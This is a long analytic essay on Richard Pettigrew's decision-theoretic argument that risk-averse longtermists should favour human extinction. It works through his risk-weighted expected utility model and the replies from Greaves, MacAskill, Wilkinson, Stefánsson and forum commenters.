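# Replies to Richard Pettigrew's argument that risk-averse longtermists should hasten human extinction

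## Pettigrew's argument of 2022 and how its numbers work

Longtermism is the view that the most urgent global priorities are those that secure and improve the very long-run future. Many longtermists belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and effort can do the most good. They usually argue from the number of people who could still live. Derek Parfit gave an early version of this argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He held that the difference between the two wars is far greater than the difference between peace and the first war. Survivors can rebuild, Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, and a population of ten billion throughout that time would live 10^19 years in total.

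With that much at stake, a tiny change in the risk of extinction can outweigh a large and nearly certain good. The Bristol philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022), illustrates this with two donations. One buys insecticidal nets and has a 90% chance of saving ten young children, who would each live another 70 years. On average, it adds 630 years of life. The other lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million billion and adds about 9,000 years of life on average.

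The comparison needs an axiology, which is an account of how good or bad outcomes are, and a decision rule for choosing when nobody knows which outcome will follow. The longtermist's rule is expected utility theory, which ranks options by the sum of the utilities of their possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, a revision of the same paper, Pettigrew (2022) accepts the axiology but replaces the rule with one that allows for aversion to risk. He argues that this change alone can turn the case for preventing extinction into a case for bringing it about.

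### Risk-weighted expected utility

Pettigrew illustrates reasonable caution with Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species, however many she has already seen. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At the other she will see 100 if the migration has not started and none if it has, which she thinks equally likely. Expected utility theory favours the second reserve, where her expected utility is 50 rather than 49. Pettigrew thinks it quite rational for her to choose the first. Her choice can't be explained in the usual way, by diminishing pleasure from each extra species, because the hundredth pleases her as much as the first. Her caution therefore has to concern utility itself.

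To make room for it he turns to risk-weighted expected utility (REU), a rule that the philosopher Lara Buchak set out in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). Take an option with three possible outcomes, with utilities u1, u2 and u3 from worst to best and probabilities p1, p2 and p3. Expected utility theory gives each outcome a weight equal to its probability. The same weight has a longer description: it is the chance of getting at least that much, minus the chance of getting more. Buchak passes both of those chances through a risk function R before subtracting:

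REU = w1 × u1 + w2 × u2 + w3 × u3

Here the worst outcome's weight, w1, is 1 − R(p2 + p3), because the donor or birdwatcher is certain to get at least that much. The middle outcome's weight, w2, is R(p2 + p3) − R(p3), and the best outcome's weight, w3, is R(p3).

R must be continuous and strictly increasing, with R(0) = 0 and R(1) = 1. If R(x) = x, the formula reduces to expected utility. Pettigrew uses functions of the form R(x) = x^k, which are risk-averse when k is above 1 because they shift weight from the best outcomes to the worse ones.

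For Sheila, the certain 49 species are worth 49 whatever her risk function, while the gamble is worth R(1/2) × 100, so she chooses the certain 49 if k is above about 1.03. Pettigrew's argument about extinction uses k of 1.5 and upwards, which he calls moderate, and that seems fair for a choice like Sheila's. At 1.5, an even chance of 100 species is worth about 35 for certain, and an 80% chance about 72. But a power function discounts small probabilities more heavily. A 10% chance of the 100 species is worth only about 3, and a chance of one in 100,000, the probability of the best outcome in his model, counts as if it were roughly one in 32 million.

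### Four futures and two charities

The model has four possible futures. One unit of utility is a year of human life at an extraordinary level of pleasure, and zero is non-existence.

| Future | What happens | Utility | Probability if nobody donates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long happy | Ten billion people at a time flourish for a billion years | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Mediocre | A long future of mixed quality, or a shorter happy one | 10^11 | about 99% |
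| Extinction | Humanity dies out within a century, at a mediocre level of happiness | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
| Long miserable | Ten billion people at a time suffer unremittingly for a billion years | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

The symmetrical values in the first and last rows reflect the assumption that pain can be as bad as the greatest pleasure is good. But Pettigrew treats a long happy future as a hundred times likelier than a long miserable one. For the sake of argument, he accepts this from longtermists, who expect the rise in average well-being over the past thousand years to continue.

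A donor with a large sum can do nothing or give to one of two charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, and the Quiet End Foundation raises it by the same amount through a peaceful and painless end. (Pettigrew writes "one in ten thousand", but the fraction beside it is 1/10^5, and only the fraction fits his results.) When the Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction, the other three futures gain probability in proportion to how likely they already were, so each of them, including the miserable one, becomes about 0.001% likelier than before.

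Donating to the Happy Future Fund greatly increases expected utility. It raises the probability of the long happy future by about one in ten billion, which adds roughly 1.01 billion units. It also raises the probability of the long miserable future by a hundredth as much, which subtracts 10 million, and the mediocre future adds a million. The net gain is about a billion units, equivalent to a billion years of human life at its best. Pettigrew compares this with saving a hundred small children for certain, which would add around seven thousand years. Donating to the Quiet End Foundation lowers expected utility by about a billion units.

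### How the ranking reverses

The donor now has the risk function R(x) = x^1.5. Pettigrew reports the resulting ranking for the August model but not the intermediate sums, so the figures below are calculated from his inputs.

The best outcome comes last in the formula, and its weight is R(p). With a probability of 10^-5, this is (10^-5)^1.5, or about 3.2 × 10^-8, which is less than a three-hundredth of the probability itself. The worst outcome's weight is one minus the transformed chance of avoiding it, 1 − (1 − 10^-7)^1.5, or about 1.5 × 10^-7. So the miserable future has nearly five times the weight of the happy one, although it is a hundred times less likely. The table shows how this affects the assessment of a donation to the Happy Future Fund.

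| Future | Weight under expected utility | Weight at k = 1.5 | Effect of the donation, expected utility | Effect of the donation, k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long happy | 0.00001 | 0.000000032 | +1,010 million | +4.8 million |
| Mediocre | 0.98999 | 0.98504 | +1.0 million | +1.5 million |
| Extinction | 0.01 | 0.01496 | negligible | negligible |
| Long miserable | 0.0000001 | 0.00000015 | −10.1 million | −15.2 million |
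| Total | 1 | 1 | +1,001 million | −8.9 million |

A donation to the Quiet End Foundation has the opposite effect and gains about 8.9 million units. Pettigrew therefore ranks the Quiet End Foundation first, doing nothing second, and the Happy Future Fund third.

Pettigrew describes the mechanism as giving more weight to the worst case and less to the best. The miserable future's weight rises by only half, while the happy future's falls by a factor of about 316. The Happy Future Fund would still lose if one discounted the happy future and left the miserable one at its plain probability. It would not lose if one raised only the miserable future's weight. At these numbers, the conclusion comes less from the extra weight on the worst case than from the steep discount on a one-in-100,000 chance of the best.

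Pettigrew does not give the value of k below which the Happy Future Fund ranks first, but it can be calculated from his numbers. The donation scales up the probabilities of the happy and miserable futures by the same tiny proportion, and their utilities are equal and opposite, so to a close approximation the two effects cancel when (10^-5)^k equals 10^-7, which gives k = 1.4. Including the small benefit from the mediocre future moves the threshold to about 1.409. At k = 1.2, the Happy Future Fund is still about 110 million units better than doing nothing. A donor exactly at the threshold would swap Sheila's even chance of 100 species for a certain 38.

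Pettigrew's model supports his conclusion for people who are moderately risk-averse. He says as much elsewhere, but at one point he extends the conclusion to anyone "even mildly risk-averse", which the model does not support. Someone who merely prefers 49 certain birds to the gamble can have a k of 1.03 or 1.1, and at those values should fund the prevention of extinction like any other longtermist.

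He also varies the inputs. The result at k = 1.5 and above holds for any prior probability of extinction, including the one in six that Toby Ord gives in *The Precipice* (2020), and for a wide range of donation effects. It is less secure if the money goes to making the future better as well as longer, and it depends on the probability of the miserable future, as the approximation above shows.

Only some changes to the axiology help the longtermist. Multiplying every utility by the same factor, say to count animals as well as people, does not change the ranking. Adding minds that would exist only in the long futures makes the happy future better and the miserable one worse, which widens the Quiet End Foundation's lead. A good with no corresponding evil can put the Happy Future Fund ahead. Art and science, for example, might make the happy future better without their absence making the miserable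 one worse. Pettigrew estimates that such goods would have to multiply the happy future's value by more than about 2.5 at k = 1.5, and by about 8 at k = 1.6.

Pettigrew resists the idea that the existence of intelligent beings would be good in itself even in the miserable future. He thinks people matter in this way because of what they might do, such as making art or caring for one another, and in the miserable future they never get to do it. He responds similarly to the point that people want humanity to continue. They want it to continue in a way that is on balance positive, he says, and a billion years of misery would thwart that wish.

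### From the risk-averse to everyone

So far, the argument's conclusion depends on the donor's attitude to risk. Pettigrew assumes that a moral choice is a rational choice made with morality's utilities and one's own attitude to risk, so a donor who is more tolerant of risk can still support the Happy Future Fund. He then argues that even these donors should choose extinction, because the choice affects other people.

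Pettigrew imagines eight climbers roped together below a dangerous stretch of mountain. If the leader falls there, they all fall and are severely injured. All eight value reaching the summit equally, fear injury equally and agree about the odds, but three are risk-averse enough to want to go down, while five want to go on. The weather is changing and the leader cannot consult the others. Pettigrew thinks she should descend, although the majority would climb. He infers that when a choice could seriously harm others, the chooser should give extra weight to the attitudes of the more risk-averse among them.

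Buchak had already proposed a rule, her Risk Principle, for choosing on behalf of one other person. Under this rule, the chooser uses that person's attitude to risk if it is known, and otherwise assumes the most risk-avoidant attitude that is still reasonable. Pettigrew finds this too strict. It would forbid taking a gamble on an acquaintance's behalf even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that the acquaintance would refuse it. Pettigrew doubts that even an acquaintance who would have refused could complain of a choice made on such good evidence. The rule also extends poorly to groups, since a government can permissibly build nuclear power stations although some reasonable citizens are cautious enough to oppose them. And he sees no duty to defer to a cautious travelling companion when the worst possible outcome is a merely good holiday.

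His replacement, the Risk Principle*, applies only where harm is possible. The chooser combines the risk attitudes that the people affected have, or probably have, and gives the more risk-averse ones more weight than their numbers or the evidence would warrant. Different futures contain different people, so the chooser does this for each possible population and then combines the results, again favouring caution. Pettigrew cites evidence that most people are risk-averse and expects this to remain true. He concludes that the combined attitude may well be cautious enough to rank the Quiet End Foundation first for every donor.

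This step is much less secure than the arithmetic before it. Pettigrew leaves open how to combine attitudes and how large the tilt should be. As an illustration, he suggests a weighted average of everyone's risk functions, but with his own numbers that method can undermine his conclusion. The calculation is again not his. Averaging risk functions also averages the risk-weighted values. A risk-neutral person counts the Happy Future Fund's donation as a gain of 1,001 million units, while a person with k = 1.5 counts it as a loss of 8.9 million. If the risk-neutral receive even 1% of the total weight and everyone else has k = 1.5, the gain outweighs the loss and the average favors the Happy Future Fund. If everyone else has k = 2, the risk-neutral need a little under 2%.

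Other methods give different results. Averaging the exponents, for example, would put a population split evenly between k = 1 and k = 2 at 1.5, which is high enough to favour extinction. The conclusion for everyone therefore depends on which method is used, and Pettigrew does not choose one. The method he sketches gives his result only with an extreme tilt towards the cautious.

### The versions, and what Pettigrew concludes

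The argument appeared before the working paper in Cardiff University's *Choosing a future for humanity* (2021), a blog post from November of that year. The post includes the birdwatcher, two roped hikers and both charities. At the end, its author rejects the conclusion and asks where the reasoning fails. Pettigrew's paper followed in January 2022 and is now Working Paper No. 2-2022 of the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford. In August 2022 he revised it under its present title and posted an adaptation on the Effective Altruism Forum. *The Monist* published the journal version, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2024).

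Pettigrew changed his numbers once, between January and August 2022. In January he put extinction at one in 1,000, the long happy future at one in a million and the long miserable future at one in a billion. He also assumed that the Happy Future Fund adds one part of probability to misery for every three it adds to happiness, although misery was initially a thousand times less likely. This assumption favours his own conclusion. With those figures, a k of about 1.08 is enough to rank the Happy Future Fund below doing nothing. The August model, in which happiness gains a hundred times as much probability as misery, is far more favourable to the longtermist, but the reversal still occurs when k is 1.5.

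The published article keeps the utilities and probabilities from the August version but changes the illustrations. Sheila is now a donor choosing between 49 extra happy lives for certain and an even chance of 100 or none. An event organiser replaces the climbers, and must spend the budget for an indoor event during the COVID-19 pandemic on either air filters or better food. The article omits the full statement of the Risk Principle* but keeps the idea behind it.

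Pettigrew has never offered the argument as advice. In the August revision he asks what the overall conclusion should be and answers, "I confess, I don't know." The *Monist* abstract presents the argument as a challenge to longtermism rather than a case for hastening extinction. In the article itself he goes a little further, saying that both conclusions seem wrong to him but that he cannot find the step at which the argument fails.

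## Defences of expected value that longtermists had already written

Pettigrew keeps the longtermist's axiology but changes the decision rule, so an obvious reply is to defend the rule he replaced, expected value. Longtermists had already defended it at length, but mostly against other critics. None of the five main works discusses his argument, though two appeared after his first version of it. They may still answer him if they show that his donor's kind of caution about humanity's future is a mistake.

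### Risk in the case for strong longtermism

In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill argue that effects on the far future matter most in the most important choices people face today. They start by ranking options by expected total welfare, then ask how much of their case depends on doing so. A later version of the paper appears in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Hilary Greaves, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad.

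They answer the question of risk aversion in only a few lines. They say that risk aversion "seems to strengthen the case", because the projects they have in mind reduce the risk of catastrophe, and cautious people have more reason than others to reduce such risks. In a footnote they mention two ways of modelling caution, a utility function that rises more and more slowly as total welfare grows and Buchak's risk function, and add that the differences are unimportant for their purposes.

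We can check this with Pettigrew's numbers. If the only possibilities are a long happy future, with a probability of 99%, and extinction, with a probability of 1%, then at k = 1.5 lowering the risk of extinction is worth about 1.5 times as much as it is under expected utility, as Greaves and MacAskill would expect. With Pettigrew's own probabilities but no long miserable future, a donation to the Happy Future Fund is still worth making, but its value falls from about 1,011 million units to about 6 million because the happy future is now unlikely. When the miserable future is included again, the donation loses 8.9 million. Risk aversion therefore strengthens the case for preventing extinction if extinction is the worst that can happen and a good future is the likely alternative, but Pettigrew assumes neither of these things.

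Strictly speaking, Greaves and MacAskill's thesis survives Pettigrew's argument. It concerns the importance of the far future, and in his model the far future still determines which option is better, since the Quiet End Foundation's gain is far greater than the good of saving a hundred children. Greaves and MacAskill also point out that longtermists can do more than prevent extinction. Even if they expected the future to be bad, they could try to improve it, for instance by making it less likely that a dictator or a badly designed AI system takes permanent control. A risk-averse donor could accept that advice, but it doesn't settle whether to raise or lower the chance of extinction when those are the options.

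### Caution about the world and caution about one's own effect

Greaves and MacAskill say more about ambiguity aversion, a preference for gambles with known probabilities. In the standard example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they bet on. Similarly, a donor might prefer bednets, whose effects researchers have measured, to projects to prevent extinction, whose chances of success are largely guesswork.

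Greaves and MacAskill reply that the donor might be averse to ambiguity about how the world will go or about what difference the donation will make. Suppose someone will already receive $100 if the unknown urn yields a red ball, and can add a bet on black from either urn. The effect of betting on the unknown urn is more ambiguous, but that bet removes the ambiguity from her total winnings, since the ball must be red or black. Greaves and MacAskill think an altruist should care about the total. They see no reason to believe that, say, preparing for pandemics makes the world's prospects more ambiguous, and they consider ambiguity aversion irrational in any case.

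The same distinction applies when the probabilities are known. Greaves told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that people who want to be sure of making a difference shouldn't work on extinction, because their own contribution has only a minuscule chance of being decisive. She added that risk aversion normally means something else. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, Thomas and colleagues (2024) argue that caution about one's own effect can violate stochastic dominance, a principle that favours an option if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some.

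None of these defences applies to Pettigrew's argument, because his probabilities are precise and his donor is cautious about how humanity's whole future goes. Risk-weighted expected utility (REU) also respects stochastic dominance, because its risk function always rises with probability.

### Tiny probabilities and enormous prizes

Greaves and MacAskill worry more about the objection from fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than any certain but modest good. They compare saving a thousand lives for certain with a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives on average, but it will almost certainly save nobody. They regard this as one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail, and conclude only tentatively that it does not.

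Part of their answer is that society's chances of preventing a catastrophe are not so small. They estimate that a billion dollars of well-aimed spending has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe from AI, and people wear cycle helmets against smaller risks. This helps less with Pettigrew's model than it seems to, because the Happy Future Fund has just as large an effect on the chance of extinction, but almost all its expected value comes from the one-in-ten-billion chance that it produces a long happy future.

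The other part is that avoiding fanaticism requires giving up too much. Here they rely on an example from Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2020), in which someone on her deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. She accepts, and he keeps offering trades that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, she has less than one chance in 10^21 of living any longer.

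The last column below, which is not in their paper, gives each ticket's value to a risk-averse chooser.

| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Probability | Expected years | Risk-weighted years, k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 | 9.99 | 9.985 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 | 99.8 | 99.7 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | about 2 in 10^22 | about 10^49,978 | about 10^49,967 |

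Someone who always trades her ticket for one with a slightly lower chance of a much larger prize ends up a fanatic, which Beckstead and Thomas call being reckless. Someone who at some point refuses a slight drop in probability, however much larger the prize becomes, is timid. The only other option is to deny transitivity, by holding that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first.

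They find timidity hard to accept. Their example starts with a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 lives. A change to the mechanism makes it save 10,000 when it works, but it now fails 1% of the time and then saves 999. That looks like a clear improvement. Each further round multiplies the main prize by ten and saves one fewer life in a failure. After 1,000 rounds, the mechanism saves nobody when it fails and has a smaller chance of saving a vast number. A timid chooser can't agree that every round was an improvement, even though each round risked at most one extra life.

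Timidity about suffering seems even worse to Beckstead and Thomas. It would mean that beyond some point a vastly longer period of misery could not outweigh a slight drop in its probability. This part of their paper helps Pettigrew's argument. A longtermist persuaded by it has to take small chances of enormous misery as seriously as small chances of enormous happiness, and so cannot dismiss Pettigrew's miserable future merely because it has only one chance in ten million.

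### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Hayden Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, argues for the fanatical conclusion from premises weaker than expected value theory. His main example is a choice between spending $2,000 on bednets, which will certainly save one life, and spending it on research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the distant future. He assumes transitivity, stochastic dominance and an axiology that adds up the value of every life. His first argument combines these assumptions with a version of the deathbed sequence, but he admits that some readers will find timidity easier to accept than fanaticism.

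Wilkinson's second argument uses Scale Independence, the principle that multiplying the value of every outcome by the same positive number doesn't change how options rank. If fanaticism is false, there is some tiny probability at which no prize, however large, beats a guaranteed good of some size. Suppose a large enough prize at that probability would beat a smaller guaranteed good. Scaling up both options until the smaller good matches the original one would then change their ranking, which violates the principle. Suppose instead that no prize at that probability beats even the most trivial guaranteed good. Then there must be two probabilities between that one and certainty, as close together as one likes, such that a trivial good at the higher probability is at least as good as an astronomical prize at the lower. He finds both results absurd.

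In the third argument, Wilkinson shows that anyone who rejects fanaticism must let past events that nobody can change affect their choices. A choice between two charities, for example, could depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt, which most people would say shouldn't matter. If the chooser is uncertain enough about the past, and the uncertainty has the right shape, adding it to both options makes the long shot stochastically dominate the safe one. She must then prefer the long shot, even though she wouldn't if she knew what had happened in Egypt.

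He strengthens the point with the example of the Indus Valley civilisation, about which scholars know less. The chooser already knows that if she spent years studying it, she would no longer think the long shot better, whatever she found. Yet until she has done the research, she must choose the long shot.

Even if these defences succeed, they do not rule out Pettigrew's rule, because it is fanatical too. Under REU, a chance p of a prize V, with nothing otherwise, is worth R(p) × V. Since R(p) is above zero whenever p is, a large enough V beats any certain good. At k = 1.5, a one-in-a-trillion chance needs a prize more than 10^18 times as large as the certain good, compared with 10^12 under expected utility. Beckstead and Thomas state that REU remains reckless unless utility has an upper bound. Wilkinson notes that it escapes fanaticism only if the risk function treats some non-zero probabilities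 as zero, which Pettigrew's power functions never do.

Pettigrew's donor would accept all 50,000 of the devil's trades. She turns down the Happy Future Fund because it also raises the probability of an equally vast misery. The arguments for fanaticism compare a small chance of something wonderful with the certainty of something modest, and they do not settle what to do when something terrible is also possible.

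### Whether remote facts should matter

The complaint about ancient Egypt is more promising. Under expected value theory, unaffected events add the same amount to every option, so they cancel out when options are compared. Under REU, they cancel out only if the chooser knows their value. Otherwise, they can change which outcomes count as extreme and therefore how much weight each outcome gets.

Adding a civilisation that no donor can affect to Pettigrew's own model shows how much this matters. Suppose the civilisation is in another galaxy and, independently of what happens on Earth, has a one-in-1,000 chance of a long happy future worth 10^19 units, and otherwise adds nothing. At k = 1.5, a donation to the Happy Future Fund then gains about 34 million units instead of losing 8.9 million, because a total of 10^19 is now much more likely than one in 100,000 and REU discounts it much less. A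 chance of about one in 14,000 for the other civilisation would be enough to reverse Pettigrew's ranking at k = 1.5, and about 0.9% would be enough at k = 2.

If the donor then learned how the other civilisation had fared, her calculation would again show a loss of 8.9 million, whether the news was good or bad. Before finding out, she would therefore be like Wilkinson's student of the Indus Valley, preferring one charity while knowing that any answer would make her prefer the other. Wilkinson needs a special kind of uncertainty to put everyone who rejects fanaticism in this position, but a single yes-or-no question about another galaxy is enough for a user of REU.

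This is the closest the earlier literature comes to an answer, though nobody in it applies the point to Pettigrew. A longtermist could reject REU because of this dependence. She could also keep REU but count value wherever it occurs, as an axiology that adds up all welfare requires. Pettigrew's ranking would then depend on leaving out the rest of the universe. Wilkinson reports an argument by the philosopher Christian Tarsney that reasonable uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets is already wide enough to favour many long shots, including some with probabilities of one in a billion. Pettigrew could respond that the calculation should include only the part of the world at stake, but he would need a reason for drawing the line there.

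### Whether caution washes out in the long run

Another defence of expected value is that caution may be reasonable but makes little practical difference. Wilkinson sets out this argument in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* in order to reject it. A donor can pay for surgery that will certainly cure one person of blindness, or support lobbying that has one chance in a hundred of curing 101. If she is cautious and makes this choice only once, she may prefer the surgery. But over enough such choices, the average result of the lobbying will almost certainly be close to its expected value, which is slightly higher than the surgery's. If she should follow the best plan for the whole series, a policy known as resolute choice, she should support the lobbying every time.

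Wilkinson proves quite generally that, under REU with a continuous risk function, the option with the higher expected value also has the higher REU if the choice is repeated enough times. The choices need not be alike, provided enough other independent risks follow.

However, "enough" can be a very large number. He puts it at eleven for the blindness example with R(x) = x^2, but this appears to be a mistake. Eleven operations cure eleven people for certain, while eleven rounds of lobbying have an REU of about 1.1. By his own formula, lobbying would have the higher REU only after roughly 320,000 rounds. The correction strengthens his conclusion that caution still matters in practice. It matters most when the stakes are high, because for any number of later choices, there is some decision large enough that they can't cancel the effect of caution. His examples include Harry Truman's decision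 to use nuclear weapons, and human extinction is at least as good an example.

H. Orri Stefánsson, in *Longtermism and social risk-taking*, is more sympathetic to the long-run argument. He considers a social planner offered an even chance of losing one unit of wellbeing or gaining two. With R(x) = x^2, the gamble is worth −0.25 and the planner declines. Two such independent gambles are still not worth taking together, but three are worth about +0.09. A far-sighted planner who treats each policy as one of many should therefore accept some risks that a short-sighted planner with the same attitudes would refuse.

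Another of his arguments doesn't require the planner to commit to a series. As with the distant civilisation, one more risk matters less to someone who already faces larger ones. If the planner is already uncertain whether the future will be worth about 0, 100 or 200 units, adding the small gamble raises the REU from 62.03 to 62.27. If the planner is sure that the future will be worth 100, adding the gamble lowers the REU from 100 to 99.75.

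The bundling argument works only if the gambles are independent. Stefánsson calculates that if the three gambles all succeed or all fail together, the bundle is worth −0.75, three times as bad as one alone. Donors to the Happy Future Fund would all be betting on the same future for humanity, so pooling a thousand donations multiplies the risk-weighted loss instead of averaging it out.

Stefánsson himself exempts gambles that could end in catastrophe. He argues that a longtermist who expects a favourable future should be more averse to extinction risk than a short-sighted planner. Suppose a planner can take a gamble with an even chance of gaining two units or going extinct, which would mean missing all later gambles. With only two more gambles to come, the planner may have little to lose. With a hundred to come, extinction would forfeit gambles that together have an expected value of 50 units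 and almost no chance of an overall loss.

The word "favourable" is a problem for Pettigrew's donor, because whether the future counts as favourable depends on the donor's attitude to risk. If nobody donates, the future in his model is worth about 99 trillion units under expected utility, but about minus 1.1 trillion under risk-weighted expected utility with k = 1.5, which is worse than certain extinction.

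## The first direct replies, 2022 to 2024: is this the right way to be risk-averse?

The first direct replies to Pettigrew came in August 2022, in the comments under his post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The commenters suspected that a rule that ranks humanity's future below certain extinction may itself be at fault. Alejandro, who had already written an essay about an earlier draft, and a commenter whom Pettigrew addresses as Richard pressed him hardest. Both doubted that anyone needs Buchak's rule to make sense of Sheila, a birdwatcher who prefers seeing 49 species for certain to an even chance of seeing 100.

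### Other explanations of Sheila's choice

Pettigrew stipulates that every new species gives Sheila the same pleasure. A respondent named Richard doubts that Pettigrew can stipulate this. If Sheila really prefers a guaranteed 49 species, he says, then she doesn't value 100 species more than twice as much as 49, and expected utility theory can explain her choice after all.

Pettigrew answers that this won't work in every case, because of a paradox that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In its usual form, many people prefer one million dollars for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of one million removed from each option. So no assignment of utilities makes both preferences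 maximise expected utility, but Buchak's rule allows both.

Alejandro thinks regret might explain such choices. If Sheila gambles and sees nothing, she will also regret giving up 49 species. Let δ be the utility she loses to that regret. The gamble's expected utility is then 50 − δ/2, so the safe reserve is better if the regret is worse than seeing two fewer species. Someone who gives up a guaranteed million and ends up with nothing might feel a similar regret. Alejandro suspects he would stop making Allais's choices if he could forget each decision as soon as he made it, and he leans weakly towards expected utility theory.

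Pettigrew accepts that a theory of regret could capture these preferences. He would want to compare a particular version of that theory with Buchak's in cases where the two differ, and he notes that Buchak has a further, if complicated, argument for hers. Pettigrew had earlier argued against Buchak's theory himself. In *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* (2015), he held that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that hers can.

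The two explanations have different implications for extinction. A donor's regret can spoil at most one life, while under expected utility theory the donation to the Happy Future Fund is worth about a billion years of life. If regret explains Sheila's caution, her example gives the donor no reason to be cautious about humanity's future.

Richard's own suggestion helps the longtermist less. If extra welfare counts for less and less as the total grows, the long happy future might be less than a hundredth as good as the long miserable one is bad, and then even expected utility theory would favour extinction. A total utilitarian can deny that extra welfare counts for less, but would then need another explanation of why caution like Sheila's has no place in morality.

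### Whether the conclusion discredits the rule

Richard mainly objects to the conclusion. Buchak's rule is appealing largely because it captures ordinary caution. But Richard is confident that ordinary people would think someone insane for asking whether to destroy the world to avoid a one-in-10-million risk of a dystopian future, when a wonderful future was vastly more likely. If he is right, the rule fails to capture ordinary caution here and loses much of its appeal.

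Pettigrew replies that expected utility theory is just as unintuitive at this scale. He says most people would also object to raising the chance of a billion-year future by one in 10^14 instead of saving a million lives now. His example needs a correction, because on his own population figures that increase is worth only 100,000 years of life, far less than a million lives. An increase of one in 100 billion is worth more under expected utility theory than saving a million young children, and most people would probably still object to choosing it.

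He adds that ordinary people may recoil because they are not total hedonist utilitarians. Richard answers that they only have to accept that the worst futures are at least as bad as the best ones are good, and he can't imagine anyone defending the world's survival by saying that a billion years of suffering isn't that bad. He also points out that expected utility theory has more than intuition behind it, so a counterintuitive result counts more against Buchak's rule than against expected utility theory. How much more depends on the further argument that Pettigrew mentioned to Alejandro, which neither side discusses.

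However, Richard's imagined question involves an easier choice than the one in Pettigrew's model. If a wonderful future had a 99% chance, risk-weighted expected utility (REU) would favour preserving the world at any k below about 920. In the model, that chance is only one in 100,000, and humanity will almost certainly get something worth a decade of excellent life for ten billion people. I suspect most people would refuse to end that world too, but that is less obvious than Richard makes it sound.

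### Whose caution should count

Alejandro accepts Pettigrew's conclusion for donors who are sufficiently averse to risk, but not its extension to everyone. He imagines Sheila, a total hedonist utilitarian who can divert a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Her friend Zero explains why he thinks this would be wrong. She listens, but is unconvinced and diverts the trolley. Alejandro thinks a risk-neutral climber can treat her companions' caution in the same way and keep climbing. Their annoyance would count because it is unpleasant, and it might even change what she should do, but their attitudes to risk would not count in themselves.

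Pettigrew doubts the analogy because Sheila and Zero disagree about what is valuable, and one of them may be mistaken, whereas an attitude to risk is more like a preference. He grants that a total utilitarian can consistently ignore other people's risk attitudes. He thinks this is the wrong moral view, but says he isn't sure how to settle the matter.

This is a large concession, because the extension to everyone depends on the Risk Principle*, his rule for choosing on behalf of others. Treating risk attitudes as preferences doesn't give a hedonist a reason to follow them either, since a hedonist cares about preferences only insofar as they affect pleasure and pain.

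Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, leaves open whether donors should use their own risk attitudes, those of the people they want to help, or a single attitude that morality requires of everyone. She expects many of these options to lead to caution, because many people are cautious. But she notes that a common S-shaped pattern of risk attitudes makes people risk-seeking about small probabilities.

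That is awkward for Pettigrew, who appeals to evidence that most people are risk-averse. His result holds only if they discount a one-in-100,000 chance of the best outcome very steeply, but people with the S-shaped pattern would inflate it. They might also inflate the chance of misery. But if, for example, each extreme outcome's weight were the square root of its probability, the happy future would get ten times as much weight as the miserable one, and the Happy Future Fund would be the best choice.

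### How unlikely the long miserable future can be

Richard also finds it hard to believe that the long miserable future has even a one in 10 million chance of happening. He thinks that suicide would offer some protection, and that rulers with enough control to prevent it could just as well make their subjects happy. Pettigrew replies that people often go on living when their lives are no longer worth living, out of hope, obligation to others or an instinct for survival.

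Richard then asks what would happen if misery were 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less likely. Pettigrew says the result is reasonably sensitive to this, but that as risk aversion increases, extinction is the preferred option at lower and lower probabilities of misery.

In his model this is true only within a narrow range. The calculation is not Pettigrew's, but it uses his inputs. If p is the probability of the miserable future, the Quiet End Foundation beats the Happy Future Fund when, to a close approximation,

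10^19 × p > 10^11 × 0.99^k + 10^19 × (10^-5)^k

The left side represents the harm of making misery more likely. The two terms on the right represent the benefits of making the mediocre future and the happy future more likely, respectively. Raising k soon makes the happy future's term negligible but barely changes the mediocre future's term, because humanity has a 99% chance of doing at least that well and even quite cautious people hardly discount a near-certainty. Once the chance of misery is below about one in 100 million, the mediocre future's term alone outweighs the harm.

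The last column of the table translates each k into Sheila's terms.

| Probability of the long miserable future | k above which extinction wins | Certain species worth as much as a 99% chance of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million (Pettigrew's figure) | 1.41 | 98.6 |
| 1 in 50 million | 1.60 | 98.4 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.94 | 98.1 |
| 1 in 200 million | 69 | 50 |
| 1 in 10 billion (1,000 times less likely) | 458 | 1 |
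| 1 in 10 trillion (1,000,000 times less likely) | 1,146 | 0.001 |

So only an absurdly cautious donor would choose extinction anywhere in the range Richard asked about. Pettigrew's answer still fails under Ord's higher estimate of extinction risk, one in six. That estimate lowers the 458 to about 25, but at that level an even chance of 100 species is worth less than a hundred-thousandth of one species.

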